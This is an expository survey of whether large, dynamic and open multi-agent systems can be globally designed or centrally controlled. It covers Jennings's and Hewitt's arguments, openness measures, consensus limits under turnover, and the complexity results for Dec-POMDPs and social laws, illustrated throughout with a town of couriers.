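# Design, Control and Oversight in Large Open Multi-Agent Systems

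## The argument against designing and controlling the whole

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another in a shared environment. An agent is a program, robot or person that observes part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue an objective. Engineers have used software agents in air traffic control, process control and transport, among other fields. Since about 1980, some researchers have argued that once such a system grows large, changes quickly and admits agents from outside, nobody can design all of it in advance or control it from one place, and that the agents must therefore make the decisions themselves.

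The argument combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### Design, control and autonomy

Suppose the couriers in a town are people on bicycles and small wheeled robots. They share kerbs, lifts and one narrow bridge, and each courier sees little more than the street ahead and the parcels it is carrying.

Global design means fixing in advance, for the whole system, what each agent does and how agents interact. In the town, this would be a plan, finished before the first working day, that sets who carries which parcels, along which streets, and who gives way on the bridge. Central control means that one decision-maker receives reports and issues commands while the system runs, as a dispatcher with a radio does. The centre is that decision-maker, and it may be a program. A system can have design without control, or control without design. A courier firm,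 for example, might have a detailed plan but no dispatcher, or a dispatcher but no plan.

Under local control, each agent's action depends only on what it and its neighbours observe. For example, a courier might wait because she sees someone already on the bridge. Her firm may well have written the rule she follows, but she can apply it for years without hearing from the firm again. So a system's behaviour can result from a designer's rules even when its control is entirely local.

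Autonomy is an agent's discretion over its actions and, in stronger degrees, over its plans and goals. A courier who picks her own streets has some autonomy, though much less than one who may turn down a job. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) explains autonomy by contrasting agents with objects, the passive building blocks of conventional programs. Any object can call another object's public procedure and the procedure will run, whereas an agent can refuse a request or make a counteroffer.

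A closed system has a fixed membership that its designer knows, such as one firm's twenty couriers. In an open system, agents can join or leave while it runs, and different parties often build and own them. The town becomes an open system once any firm may send couriers into it. A dynamic system is one whose tasks, conditions or connections change while it runs. Roadworks make the town dynamic even if no courier joins or leaves. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody specified in any single agent. For example, if every courier prefers the quickest street, that street may jam each morning, though no courier was programmed to cause a jam.

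### Where the argument comes from

Control engineers made a version of this argument early. Athans (1978), in *Advances and Open Problems on the Control of Large Scale Systems*, surveyed work on decentralised control and concluded that the centralised design methods then available, classical and modern, had reached a limit. Better methods could in principle overturn that conclusion.

Hewitt and de Jong (1982), in *Open Systems*, started instead from who builds the parts. They expected computer applications to rely increasingly on communication between subsystems that people had developed separately because of competition, different goals and responsibilities, economics, and geographical distance. Faster computers would not remove any of these reasons. Each subsystem would also keep evolving after its builders had connected it to the rest. There would be no "global objects", so the only thing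 all the subsystems would have in common is the ability to communicate. For example, two courier firms in the town may have different maps, different names for the same building and different ideas of what counts as a delivery. They can count only on being able to send each other messages.

*The challenge of open systems*, a chapter in Partridge's 1990 collection, argues that decision-making in open systems is decentralised because the computers, people and agencies in them deal with one another at arm's length, without direct access to each other's internal information. This hardly depends on size, since even two firms with three couriers each would deal with one another this way. Open systems also change continuously, because people keep adding computers, users and software. The stores of knowledge in them permanently contradict one another, since privacy keeps them apart and no one can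 update all of them at once.

The chapter reprints an article Hewitt published in 1985. It recommends treating such systems more as one treats the design and management of an organisation than as AI research did at the time. *Offices are Open Systems* (Hewitt, 1987) continued this approach by proposing due process, a notion familiar from law, as a central activity in how organisations handle information. The two ideas fit together because, if the records will never agree, an organisation needs some accepted procedure for acting anyway.

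The fullest statement is Jennings's article, which grew out of a lecture he gave in Stockholm in 1999. He used these observations to argue that software should be built from components that can decide, while running, whom to deal with, when, and about what. Interactions in a complex system, he argued, occur "at unpredictable times, for unpredictable reasons, between unpredictable components", so it is futile to try to analyse them all at design time. His case rests on the interactions that designers cannot foresee, though he grants that complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that most interaction stays inside subsystems, where designers can foresee more of it.

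He also argues that moving decisions outward can improve their quality. A component that chooses its own actions can respond to its actual situation, whereas one that takes orders depends on someone else's picture of that situation, which may be wrong. On his account, moving know-how out of a central store and into the components also simplifies control of the whole and reduces the coupling between components.

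Jennings's worked example is a factory that makes goods to order, such as cars built to a customer's specification. The industry usually relied on a global schedule, typically covering one day, which fixed when each part left the store, which machines it visited and what each machine did to it. He reports that factories rarely kept to the schedule because machines failed and operations ran long. The plant controller then had to choose between a costly rescheduling and continuing with a plan that no longer matched what was happening on the shop floor.

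Several companies tried an alternative, in which software agents represent both the parts and the machines:

- The agent for a part has the objective of reaching the end of the line with a given set of operations done.
- The agent for a machine has the objective of maximising throughput, and it decides which parts to accept and in what order.
- To get an operation done, the part's agent negotiates with the agent of a machine that can do it.
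- When two parts must meet at a joining machine, their agents coordinate the arrival time. If one part is late, its agent informs the others and they rearrange the meeting.
- If a faulty operation ruins a part, the agents of the remaining parts negotiate for a replacement.

The day's schedule comes out of the bargaining piece by piece, without anyone writing it, so a breakdown at one machine changes only the arrangements that depended on it. Couriers could work similarly. Jennings mentions one standard procedure, the Contract Net Protocol, in which an agent with a task advertises it to agents it believes capable, interested agents bid, and the task goes to the best bidder. A courier with a flat tyre could advertise her remaining parcels this way without having to tell any dispatcher.

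Jennings credits the factory systems with higher throughput and greater robustness to failure, but he gives no figures and refers the reader to other reports. He writes that the most persuasive case for agents would be quantitative data showing their superiority on standard measures such as productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. No such data existed, he says, and rival methods of software engineering had none either. His article contains no theorem or experiment. It draws on more than ten years of building such systems, and words like "futile" and "impossible" are best read as the judgement of an experienced practitioner.

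Jennings then extends the case to open networks such as the Internet, where, he says, no single organisation is in control, the software represents many different interests, and change is constant. The "system" is whatever independently developed programs are interacting at a given instant, so a designer has no known whole to divide into parts. Jennings does not separate these conditions, although divided ownership and constant change can each occur without the other.

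If the agents decide for themselves, something still has to keep the result tolerable, and this is the central problem of Castelfranchi's *Engineering Social Order* (2000). By social order he means, broadly, any sufficiently stable pattern in a system, whether the agents reproduce it through their own actions or some of them orchestrate it on purpose. The engineer wants desirable order, which may mean desirable to the designer, an observer or the participants. Castelfranchi says that computer scientists try to secure order with rigid formal rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices. He thinks these are not enough on their own and that a more social approach is needed as well, in particular control that agents exercise over one another. He wants designers to use every approach available. The town could, for example, put a gate on the bridge that admits one courier at a time,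 but it is much harder to think of a gate that stops a courier from leaving parcels out in the rain.

### What Jennings lists as the cost

Jennings devotes a section of his article to drawbacks that are intrinsic to the agent approach, so they would affect a system of ten couriers as well as one of ten thousand. He leaves out the problems of large software in general, of distributed and concurrent programs, and of software that must cope with an unpredictable environment.

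The patterns and outcomes of interaction are unpredictable. Each agent decides during operation which of its objectives require interaction, which agents to approach and when. It bases these decisions on its internal state, what it perceives and the organisational relations in force at the time. Knowing that courier A will ask courier B to take a parcel is not enough to predict the outcome, because B may agree, refuse or negotiate a different request.

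Emergent behaviour also makes it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to predict the behaviour of the whole from its parts. Jennings says that emergence may be what makes a simulation of a society or a market accurate, but that the aim is to minimise it in systems where people want predictability.

Designers can get round both difficulties by using interaction protocols whose properties they can analyse formally, imposing a rigid organisational structure, or narrowing the range of things agents may negotiate about. These methods make the system more predictable but remove some of the flexibility that was the reason for using agents, and Jennings says they limit the power of the approach. In the longer term, he hoped for a "social level" of description that would let engineers predict the behaviour of a whole organisation of agents without examining each agent's program. In 2000 he could offer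 only a preliminary version.

### The argument in six steps

None of these writers sets the argument out in numbered steps. Put together, their claims run as follows.

1. **Size defeats advance design.** As agents multiply, the ways in which they can interact multiply much faster, and no designer can work through them before the system runs.
2. **Change defeats central control.** While the system runs, tasks and conditions alter faster than a centre can collect reports, decide, and send commands back.
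3. **Openness removes both knowledge of the members and authority over them.** When outside parties can bring in their own agents, the designer does not know who the members will be or how they work inside, and has no standing to command them.
4. **So neither global design nor central control is feasible** in a system that is large, dynamic and open.
5. **Autonomous local agents must decide whatever nobody can decide globally.**
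6. **So designers give up some control and some oversight**, where oversight is the ability of responsible people to foresee, observe, attribute and stop what agents do.

The steps are claims of different kinds, and different things would count as evidence for them.

The step about size is, in its simplest form, a claim about computation. If each of *n* couriers can choose among *k* routes, there are *k*ⁿ joint plans. With ten routes each, ten couriers have ten billion joint plans and a hundred couriers have 10¹⁰⁰, far more than any computer could list. The number of pairs who might get in each other's way grows more slowly, as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, from 45 to 4,950. On this reading, the designer could know every relevant fact and still be unable to go through all the plans. Jennings's own version is about information. His designer does not know which interactions will arise, and unlimited computing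 power would not supply the missing facts.

The step about change also mainly concerns information, specifically its age. If a courier's report takes a minute to arrive, the dispatcher takes a minute to decide and the command takes a minute to go out, the command fits the streets as they were three minutes earlier. That delay does no harm when jams last an hour, but it makes the command useless on a bridge that clears every thirty seconds. The step also involves some computation, since working out a new plan takes time.

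Openness adds a problem of authority, which neither of the earlier steps involves. The dispatcher may know exactly where a rival firm's courier is heading and may have computed the ideal route for him, but he can still ignore her. Better sensors and faster machines don't change that. Openness also means not knowing who the members are or how they work, which is again a problem of information. The arm's-length relationships in the chapter from Partridge's collection concern this second problem.

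Step 4 combines the first three steps and applies only to systems that have all three properties. Only the claim about size applies to a very large fleet with a single owner and steady work.

Step 5 is a claim about who should have the authority to decide instead. Jennings supports it largely by arguing that the agent on the spot knows its own situation better than anyone else does. The step moves from global to local decisions, and also from local decisions to autonomous ones. The courier who waits at the bridge because her firm's rule tells her to is making a local decision but not an autonomous one.

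The last step combines authority and information. Giving up control means giving up the power to command. Three of the four parts of oversight (foreseeing, observing and attributing) depend on what the responsible people can find out. The fourth, stopping an agent, also requires the power to do so. Jennings's two drawbacks directly concern foresight. They leave open how much people can observe once the system is running, whether they can trace a bad outcome to a particular agent, and whether they can stop an agent.

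## What makes a system open

Hewitt's open systems were also large and dynamic, and had many owners and sites. But each of these properties can occur without the others, and each causes different problems.

### Five properties that often occur together

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that agents may enter and leave an open system "without necessarily notifying other agents". Nearly all the research they surveyed, on how one agent can predict another, assumes a closed system. Their definition leaves open how many agents there are, how fast conditions change, where the agents are and who owns them. Each of the following systems has one of the five properties and lacks the other four:

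- A hospital runs three delivery robots on one corridor, and every few months it retires one or buys another. This system is open.
- A research team simulates a million traders on one computer, with the same traders and the same market rules throughout. This system is large.
- Two robot arms in one factory sort parts from a belt, and the mix of parts changes every second. This system changes fast.
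- A water company has four pump controllers at reservoirs a hundred kilometres apart, and they hold the same water levels year after year. This system is physically distributed.
- Two companies each keep one program on a shared server, and the programs settle a single account on the last day of each month. This system has divided ownership.

Size and openness tend to go together because, as Hendrickx and Martin (2017) point out in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, the chance of some agent failing grows with the number of agents. If a courier stays with her firm for 100 days on average, a firm with 20 couriers loses one about every five days, and a firm with 2,000 loses about 20 a day. They accept that an engineer can treat the membership as fixed when agents rarely arrive or leave during the joint task. The hospital can therefore ignore its turnover when it plans a ten-minute delivery.

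A small system can fail that test too. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, 2016) describes a small ground unit that fights a wildfire alongside other units. A unit may run out of water or become exhausted and leave for a while, with no way to radio the others. The others then plan as if it were still there. All the units are on the same side, so the only problem is missing information.

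Divided ownership adds a problem of authority, because each owner can inspect, rewrite and switch off only its own agents. In *Agent decision-making in open mixed networks*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) studied groups of people and programs whose members differ in capabilities, goals and strategies, and who may cooperate or compete. Two courier firms with permanent fleets have this authority problem even though their joint system is closed. A single firm that hires and dismisses couriers every day runs an open system, but it can give every newcomer the same rulebook.

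Divided ownership therefore causes the loss of authority that the argument's third step attributes to openness. Openness alone removes only the fixed list of members. The two together are harder to deal with than either one. Two permanent owners can negotiate a contract once, but an open system with many owners keeps receiving unfamiliar programs from parties the designer may never have dealt with.

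### Agents, tasks and abilities

*Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of openness: agent openness, where agents come and go; task openness, where tasks come and go; and type openness, where agents' capabilities change. The website of OASYS, a research group on open agent systems, illustrates type openness with office workers who take on new responsibilities when promoted and robots that lose abilities when damaged. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) calls this third kind frame openness and includes changes in goals and preferences.

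Only agent openness changes which agents belong to the system, and task openness is one way a system can be dynamic. But a change in an agent's goals or abilities is closer to a change of membership than it seems. If a courier's habits change overnight, her colleagues' knowledge of her becomes as useless as if a stranger had replaced her.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested agent and task openness in a simulated wildfire. Firefighters stand at fixed positions on a small grid, fires start, spread and burn out, and a firefighter who runs out of suppressant leaves to refill. Extinguishing a fire of size *s* earns 2ˢ points, and letting it burn out loses the same number. A conventional learned program has a fixed list of outputs, one for each action, so it has no output for a fire that starts later. Their program, PLATO, instead scores each burning fire against a summary of the current team, so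 its list of choices grows and shrinks with the number of fires. During training, a central component that sees the whole grid evaluates the decisions, but afterwards each firefighter decides alone.

On a three-by-three grid with no openness, PLATO and two other learning methods each averaged 8.00 points, and a third averaged 7.63. With spreading fires, random ignitions and departing firefighters, PLATO averaged 80.53 and the best of the other methods averaged 47.24. More fires mean more points to win, so only scores within one set-up are comparable. Methods that perform almost identically in a closed system can therefore perform very differently in an open one. But when PLATO was trained on a two-by-three grid and moved to the three-by-three grid without retraining, it averaged only 4.95 in the most open set-up, while two of the other methods averaged 25.31 and 27.16. All the firefighters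 in a PLATO team share one learned policy, so these experiments concern openness under a single owner.

### How much of the design a newcomer changes

Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013), in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, measure how open a system is by the work needed when an agent joins or leaves. They write a formal model of the system, with a separate module for each agent that specifies its states, its actions, the signals it sends and how it interprets the signals it receives. They then add a new agent and count the smallest number of steps needed to turn the result into a proper model of the same kind of system, without deleting the new agent. A perfectly open system needs zero steps, and at the other extreme every new agent requires a complete redesign. They measure removal the same way.

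How easily a new agent can join a system depends on the agent. In one of the paper's examples, several trains share a tunnel, and a controller admits one train at a time. The controller's module lists every train by name, so adding a train requires new entries there, but the other trains' modules can stay as they are. A second controller would be much harder to add, because the design relies on a single agent granting permission.

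David Chaum published the dining cryptographers puzzle in 1988. Some cryptographers have dined together, and either one of them or their employer is paying. They want to know which, without exposing a colleague who wishes to pay anonymously. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she sees match, except that a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite. Every coin affects two announcements, so if nobody reversed hers, the number of announced mismatches is even. An odd number means that a cryptographer is paying, but doesn't reveal who.

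Jamroga and colleagues model three versions, which differ in how the cryptographers communicate. The table shows the steps needed to add one cryptographer when *n* are already present.

| Version | Communication | Steps | With 10 present | With 1,000 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC2 | A direct channel between every pair | 10*n* + 54 | 154 | 10,054 |
| DC1 | Broadcast, with fixed neighbours | 54 | 54 | 54 |
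| DC0 | Broadcast; cryptographers find their own neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 54 steps in DC1, 10 relink the newcomer's neighbours, 36 change the agent that picks the payer, and 8 change the agent that counts announcements. DC2 needs ten more steps for each cryptographer already present, because each must have a channel to the newcomer. The exact figures depend on the notation, but the growth pattern is informative. Jamroga and colleagues consider the gap between 54 and zero more important than it looks, because new agents can join without that work only if the number is zero. Otherwise, somebody has to work out a correct procedure for admitting members and carry it out each time.

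DC0 achieves this by moving work from the design stage to the running system, where the cryptographers need several rounds of announcing and listening before everyone has two neighbours. It also keeps two central agents, one that checks that no more than one cryptographer intends to pay and one that counts the announcements. A system can therefore be perfectly open by this measure and still depend on central agents. The designer also fixed the whole protocol in advance, without knowing which cryptographers would join.

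The measure assumes that the newcomer is another cryptographer of the same design. If one guest reverses her announcement without having paid, an even count becomes odd and everyone gets the wrong answer.

### What turnover does to a simple joint task

Suppose four couriers want to know their average delay this morning, but nobody collects the figures. Each starts with her own delay. Whenever two meet, both replace their numbers with the average of the two. A meeting leaves the total unchanged and never widens the spread, so in a closed system all four numbers approach the true average. Researchers call this kind of procedure gossip.

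Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, calculated what happens when members keep changing. Each arrival or departure changes the length of the list of numbers that describes the system, which also complicates controllability in the exact sense. They therefore track quantities that make sense at any size, chiefly the disagreement

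Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*ᵢ is agent *i*'s current number and *x̄* is the mean of those numbers. A meeting between randomly chosen agents multiplies the expected disagreement by 1 − 1/*n*. With four agents, each meeting removes a quarter of it on average, and after nine meetings about 7.5 per cent remains.

In their illustration with four agents, one agent leaves once every nine averaging steps on average, and a new agent with a new number immediately replaces it. The numbers get closer together between replacements, and each newcomer spreads them out again. For example, if all four couriers hold 10 minutes and a newcomer holding 30 replaces one of them, the mean rises from 10 to 15 and the disagreement from 0 to 75.

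The expected disagreement settles at

Δ = σ² (1 − 1/*n*) / (1 + ρ(1 − 1/(2*n*))),

where σ² is the variance of the newcomers' numbers and ρ is the average number of averaging steps per replacement. With *n* = 4 and ρ = 9, this is 6/71 of σ², or about 8.5 per cent. It stays there however long the couriers continue.

Size makes little difference to this result. As *n* grows without limit, the lasting disagreement rises only from 8.5 to 10 per cent of σ² if ρ stays at 9. In general it approaches *p*σ², where *p* is the share of events that are replacements, as Hendrickx and Martin found for an earlier version of the model. Keeping ρ constant means that a larger system has proportionally more meetings and more replacements, as happens if each agent keeps to its own rate. If ρ rises to 99, the lasting disagreement in a very large system falls to 1 per cent of σ², and in a closed system of any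 size it falls to zero.

Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues also let arrivals and departures occur separately, so the number of agents varies. The disagreement then stays below roughly σ² divided by the number of averaging steps per departure for each agent present. If agents arrive but never leave, the expected disagreement goes to zero, because each newcomer is a smaller share of a growing group.

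The couriers can also agree on a wrong average. Suppose the four delays are 10, 10, 10 and 50 minutes, and the couriers have all reached the correct average of 20. The courier with the 50-minute delay leaves, and a newcomer with a delay of 10 arrives. The true average of those present is now 10, but the couriers hold 20, 20, 20 and 10. Further averaging takes them to 17.5, because the three remaining couriers' values still include the departed courier's delay.

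### A limit on every algorithm

Gossip is a crude method, so a better one might be expected to track the true average exactly. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that under continual random replacement no method can. They assume the following:

- The system always has *N* agents, because a newcomer immediately replaces anyone who leaves.
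- Each agent leaves at random, at rate λᵣ, regardless of its value and of what the others do, and nobody announces the replacement.
- Newcomers' values are independent, with a known mean and variance σ².
- The agents know *N*, the rates and the distribution of values. They share a clock, have unlimited memory, and can pass on everything they know whenever they communicate.

The last assumption is deliberately generous, since a limit that holds for such well-informed agents also holds for agents that know less.

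The proof depends on how old each agent's information is. Suppose a courier last heard about a colleague *s* days ago. The colleague is still there with probability *p* = e^(−λᵣ*s*). If values are measured from the known mean, the best guess is *p* times the old value, and its expected squared error is (1 − *p*²)σ². The error is zero when the information is fresh, and very old information is no better than none. Averaging this error over everyone each agent needs to know about gives the limit for the whole system.

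In the easiest case they consider, each agent learns the current values of all the others at random times, at rate λₚ, and each newcomer inherits its predecessor's memory. Even then, the long-run mean squared error of any algorithm is at least

((*N* − 1)/*N*²) · σ² / (1 + λₚ/(2λᵣ)).

The ratio λₚ/λᵣ is the average number of complete updates an agent receives during its stay. Suppose ten couriers have delays with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. A courier who knows only her own delay has a typical error of 6 minutes in estimating the average. Ten complete updates per stay reduce that error to about 2.4 minutes at best.

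This limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N* as the system grows, because the average of many independent values usually lies close to the known mean and is therefore easy to guess. Plain gossip doesn't use the known mean, and in simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents its error hardly depended on system size.

Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx derive a stricter limit for agents that communicate only in pairs. Information about a given agent then spreads like an infection, passing from one agent to another when they meet and disappearing when an informed agent leaves. The simulated gossip method performed clearly worse than even this limit, although its error fell in a similar way as meetings became more frequent.

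These results count against computing an exact average in an open system, but they don't favour local agents over a centre. A dispatcher who periodically receives a report from every courier is in much the same position as an agent that receives complete updates, and she can bring her minimum error as close to zero as she likes by getting reports more often. Couriers who learn only from those they meet have a higher minimum error. Local agents have an advantage when the task doesn't require the average, as when two couriers decide who crosses the bridge first.

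Some newer work reports errors that do vanish in open systems. In the simulations in *Fully Distributed State Estimation for Multi-agent Systems* (2025), after an agent joins or leaves a small group, the affected agents recompute their settings and the errors again approach zero. Membership stays fixed after the change, which gives the errors time to shrink. *Multi-cluster distributed optimization in open multi-agent systems over directed graphs* (2025) simulates seven agents, three of which may come and go. The error falls while membership is stable and can jump when an agent, particularly a well-connected one, arrives or departs. The correct answer also changes, because it depends on which agents are present.

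*Distributed Quantized Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Dynamic Communication Links* (2025) makes the stronger claim that agents almost surely reach the average, to within rounding, in finite time. This is compatible with the lower bound, because reaching the average at some moment is easier than keeping it. No algorithm can have the right answer immediately after an unannounced replacement. A lasting guarantee would need a pause in arrivals and departures, notice from the agents arriving or leaving, or a different target.

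### Members who ignore the rule

All the averaging results assume that every member follows the rule, which open membership doesn't guarantee. Suppose three couriers hold 10 and a fourth always reports 50. A courier who meets her moves to 30, and after a second meeting with her to 40. The three keep averaging among themselves, but each meeting with the fourth raises their average, and eventually they all hold 50. One stubborn member has determined the whole answer without anyone joining or leaving. By comparison, turnover in the four-agent illustration left a disagreement of 8.5 per cent of σ².

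*Consensus Tracking of Perturbed Open Multi-Agent Systems with Repelling Antagonistic Interactions* (2025) allows for some hostility between agents, which can push one another's values apart. It proves that the error eventually stays within a bound if the system spends a large enough share of its time in stable configurations. The bound depends partly on outside disturbances and partly on the jumps that occur when the membership changes. But the designer specifies the equations for this repulsion, and an agent run by a rival firm need not follow them.

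A firm that owns every courier can install the averaging rule in each one and replace a courier that malfunctions. When ownership is divided, the members first have to judge whose numbers to believe. Researchers have built models of trust and reputation for this purpose, including FIRE, but Hendrickx and Martin noted in 2017 that research on how such algorithms behave was mostly empirical.

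## Whether joint behaviour can be designed in advance

The first step of the argument is that, as agents multiply, no designer can work through all the ways they might interact. This depends on whether designers of agent teams have a shortcut, not just on the number of possibilities, because a good algorithm can often find the best option without listing the others. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest way across a country without examining every sequence of roads.

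### A team whose members see different things

Researchers often study this question with a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team that shares one objective but whose members see different parts of the situation. For two agents, the model consists of:

- a finite set *S* of states, one of which is the starting state
- a set of actions for each agent, *A*₁ and *A*₂
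- the probability *P*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) that the state changes from *s* to *s*′ when the agents take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂
- the reward *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) that the team receives for that change
- a set of possible observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and the probability of each pair of observations
- a horizon *T*, which is the number of steps the task lasts.

For two couriers, a state might record where each courier is and whether the bridge is blocked. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on how the team got there.

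The designer knows all these tables and must write a policy for each agent. A policy prescribes an action for every sequence of observations the agent may have made. Once the task begins, the agents can communicate only if the model includes messages among their actions and observations. The set of policies, called a joint policy, is therefore a complete global design that each agent carries out using only its own observations.

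Suppose a courier at the bridge acts three times, choosing each time to cross or wait, and between actions sees the bridge as either clear or occupied. She has one possible history before her first action, when she has seen nothing, two before her second and four before her third. A deterministic policy chooses one of the two actions for each of these seven histories, so she has 2⁷ = 128 such policies. Two couriers have 128² = 16,384 joint policies, and ten have 128¹⁰ = 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²¹.

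In general, *n* agents with |*A*| actions and |Ω| observations each have

|*A*|^(*n*(|Ω|^*T* − 1)/(|Ω| − 1))

joint policies. The number of agents multiplies the exponent, whereas each extra step roughly doubles it when there are two observations. Time therefore matters more than team size in this count: one courier with a seven-step task has 2¹²⁷ policies, more than eighteen couriers with a three-step task.

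### Two agents are enough

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) established how hard it is to find a good joint policy. They posed the problem as a yes-or-no question: given the tables and a number *K*, does any joint policy have an expected total reward of at least *K*? The table compares their answer with earlier results for a single decision-maker. All four results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

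| Problem | Who decides | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One decision-maker | The whole state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One decision-maker | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP | Two or more agents | Different parts, which together reveal the whole state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents | Different parts, which may leave some of the state hidden | NEXP-complete |

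P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if finding one takes longer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. They have not proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

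A decision-maker who sees the whole state can plan backwards from the last step. She finds the best action for each state at that step, then uses those results for the step before, and so on. She never has to consider how she reached a state. If she sees only part of the state, she can still summarise her past observations as a probability for each possible state.

Two couriers can't rely on such a summary. When one sees a clear bridge, her best action depends on what her colleague will do, which depends on what he has seen, and she doesn't know what that is. Each courier's best action therefore depends on the other's whole policy. The designer has to choose both complete policies together, and just writing them down can take exponential time.

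The proof turns a puzzle about tiles into a task for two agents. The puzzle specifies a square board, several types of tile, and rules for which types may lie next to each other. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill the whole board without breaking the rules. The board can be enormous compared with its description, since thirty binary digits can specify a side of a billion squares.

In the team version of the tile puzzle, each agent receives the position of a randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent received. The team loses points if both agents have the same square and name different tiles, or if their squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. To guarantee no loss, both agents must answer from a single legal tiling that the designer worked out beforehand. Deciding whether a loss-free joint policy exists is therefore at least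 as hard as solving the tile puzzle, which is NEXP-complete.

The model would become exponentially large if its state recorded both positions. To avoid this, Bernstein and colleagues have the agents repeat their positions digit by digit after answering. The model stores only one digit of each position, and the agents don't know which, so they can't safely misreport any digit.

The comparison separates the effect of dividing information from the effect of adding agents. In a Dec-MDP, the agents together observe the full state. If one dispatcher received all their observations instantly and issued every command, the problem would be an ordinary MDP, which is in P. Dividing the same observations between two agents raises the complexity to NEXP, and it remains in that class with a thousand agents.

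Adding agents makes joint behaviour harder to design, even when a central dispatcher will see everything. Ten couriers who can each be in 100 places have 10²⁰ joint positions, too many in practice even for an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states. A separate difficulty arises when each agent sees only part of the situation, which can happen with as few as two robot arms at one conveyor belt.

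How long information stays divided also matters. Bernstein and colleagues cite an algorithm by Hsu and Marcus (1982) that is tractable if the agents share what they know about the state at every step, even with a one-step delay. Ooi and Wornell (1996) let agents share it only every *K* steps. The number of states their algorithm must handle grows doubly exponentially with *K*, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

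If the task has no final step, no algorithm can solve every case. This undecidability is not specific to teams, because Madani, Hanks and Condon had already proved it for a single agent that sees only part of the state.

### What a worst case leaves open

NEXP-completeness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every Dec-POMDP, but many individual ones may be easy. The tile task is also highly contrived. Two agents receive random positions on a vast board and lose points for any inconsistency, and few delivery jobs are like that.

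Accepting a design that is merely good enough makes the designer's work easier only when simple policies meet the standard. The problem Bernstein and colleagues analysed already involves reaching a threshold *K* rather than finding the best possible policy. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that even guaranteeing a policy close to the best one remains NEXP-hard.

A simple rule is often enough. If the couriers only need to avoid collisions on the bridge, a designer can give northbound couriers priority during even minutes and southbound couriers priority during odd ones, with a pause at each change to clear the bridge. The rule wastes time whenever traffic is one-sided, but it avoids a search through 10²¹ joint policies. It works for ten couriers or a thousand, as long as the queues stay manageable.

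### Programs, prohibitions and proofs

A designer might require only that the system behave acceptably, rather than that it maximise rewards. Pnueli and Rosner studied this problem for programs that run indefinitely in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990). The designer starts with a diagram showing which signals each program can read and write, and a requirement in temporal logic, such as "every request eventually receives an answer". The task is to decide whether there are programs that meet the requirement whatever signals arrive from outside.

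Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide, for every diagram and requirement, whether suitable programs exist. This holds even for two programs, if each has its own outside input and neither receives the other's. The proof uses a requirement that makes each program write out a computation stage by stage. The outside inputs determine when each program starts, and neither program has information about how far the other has got. The two outputs must match or follow on from each other correctly, so the programs are guaranteed to meet the requirement only if both write out the genuine computation. An algorithm that always decided whether suitable programs exist would therefore decide whether any given computation ever ends, which Turing proved impossible.

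For a single program that reads all the inputs, the same question is decidable, although the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement. Dividing the information therefore makes the question undecidable here, unlike in the Dec-POMDP without a final step. The question is also decidable if the programs form a pipeline, in which each passes signals to the next, though the time needed in the worst case is enormous.

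Designers can also let the agents make their own plans and only forbid certain actions, as traffic law does for drivers. *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) analyses how hard it is to find suitable prohibitions. In its model, the designer knows each agent's states and actions and how the agents' actions affect one another. Some states are "focal", meaning that an agent may at some time want to reach them. A social law forbids particular actions in particular states, and it is useful if every agent can still get from any focal state to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law.

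If such a law forbids too little, couriers can block one another on the bridge, and if it forbids too much, some can't reach the other side. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in general, and identified conditions under which it takes only polynomial time. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but no known algorithm solves every case that quickly. Planners still routinely solve large practical cases, such as timetables.

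The social-law problem and the Dec-POMDP use different models, so their complexity classes don't measure exactly how much a single change reduces the difficulty. It is still fairly clear why a law is easier to design than a joint policy. A joint policy must specify what each agent does after every possible history, whereas a law can be a short list of prohibitions that leaves the rest of the planning to the agents. The drawback is that the designer no longer knows which routes the couriers will take, only that each of them has one.

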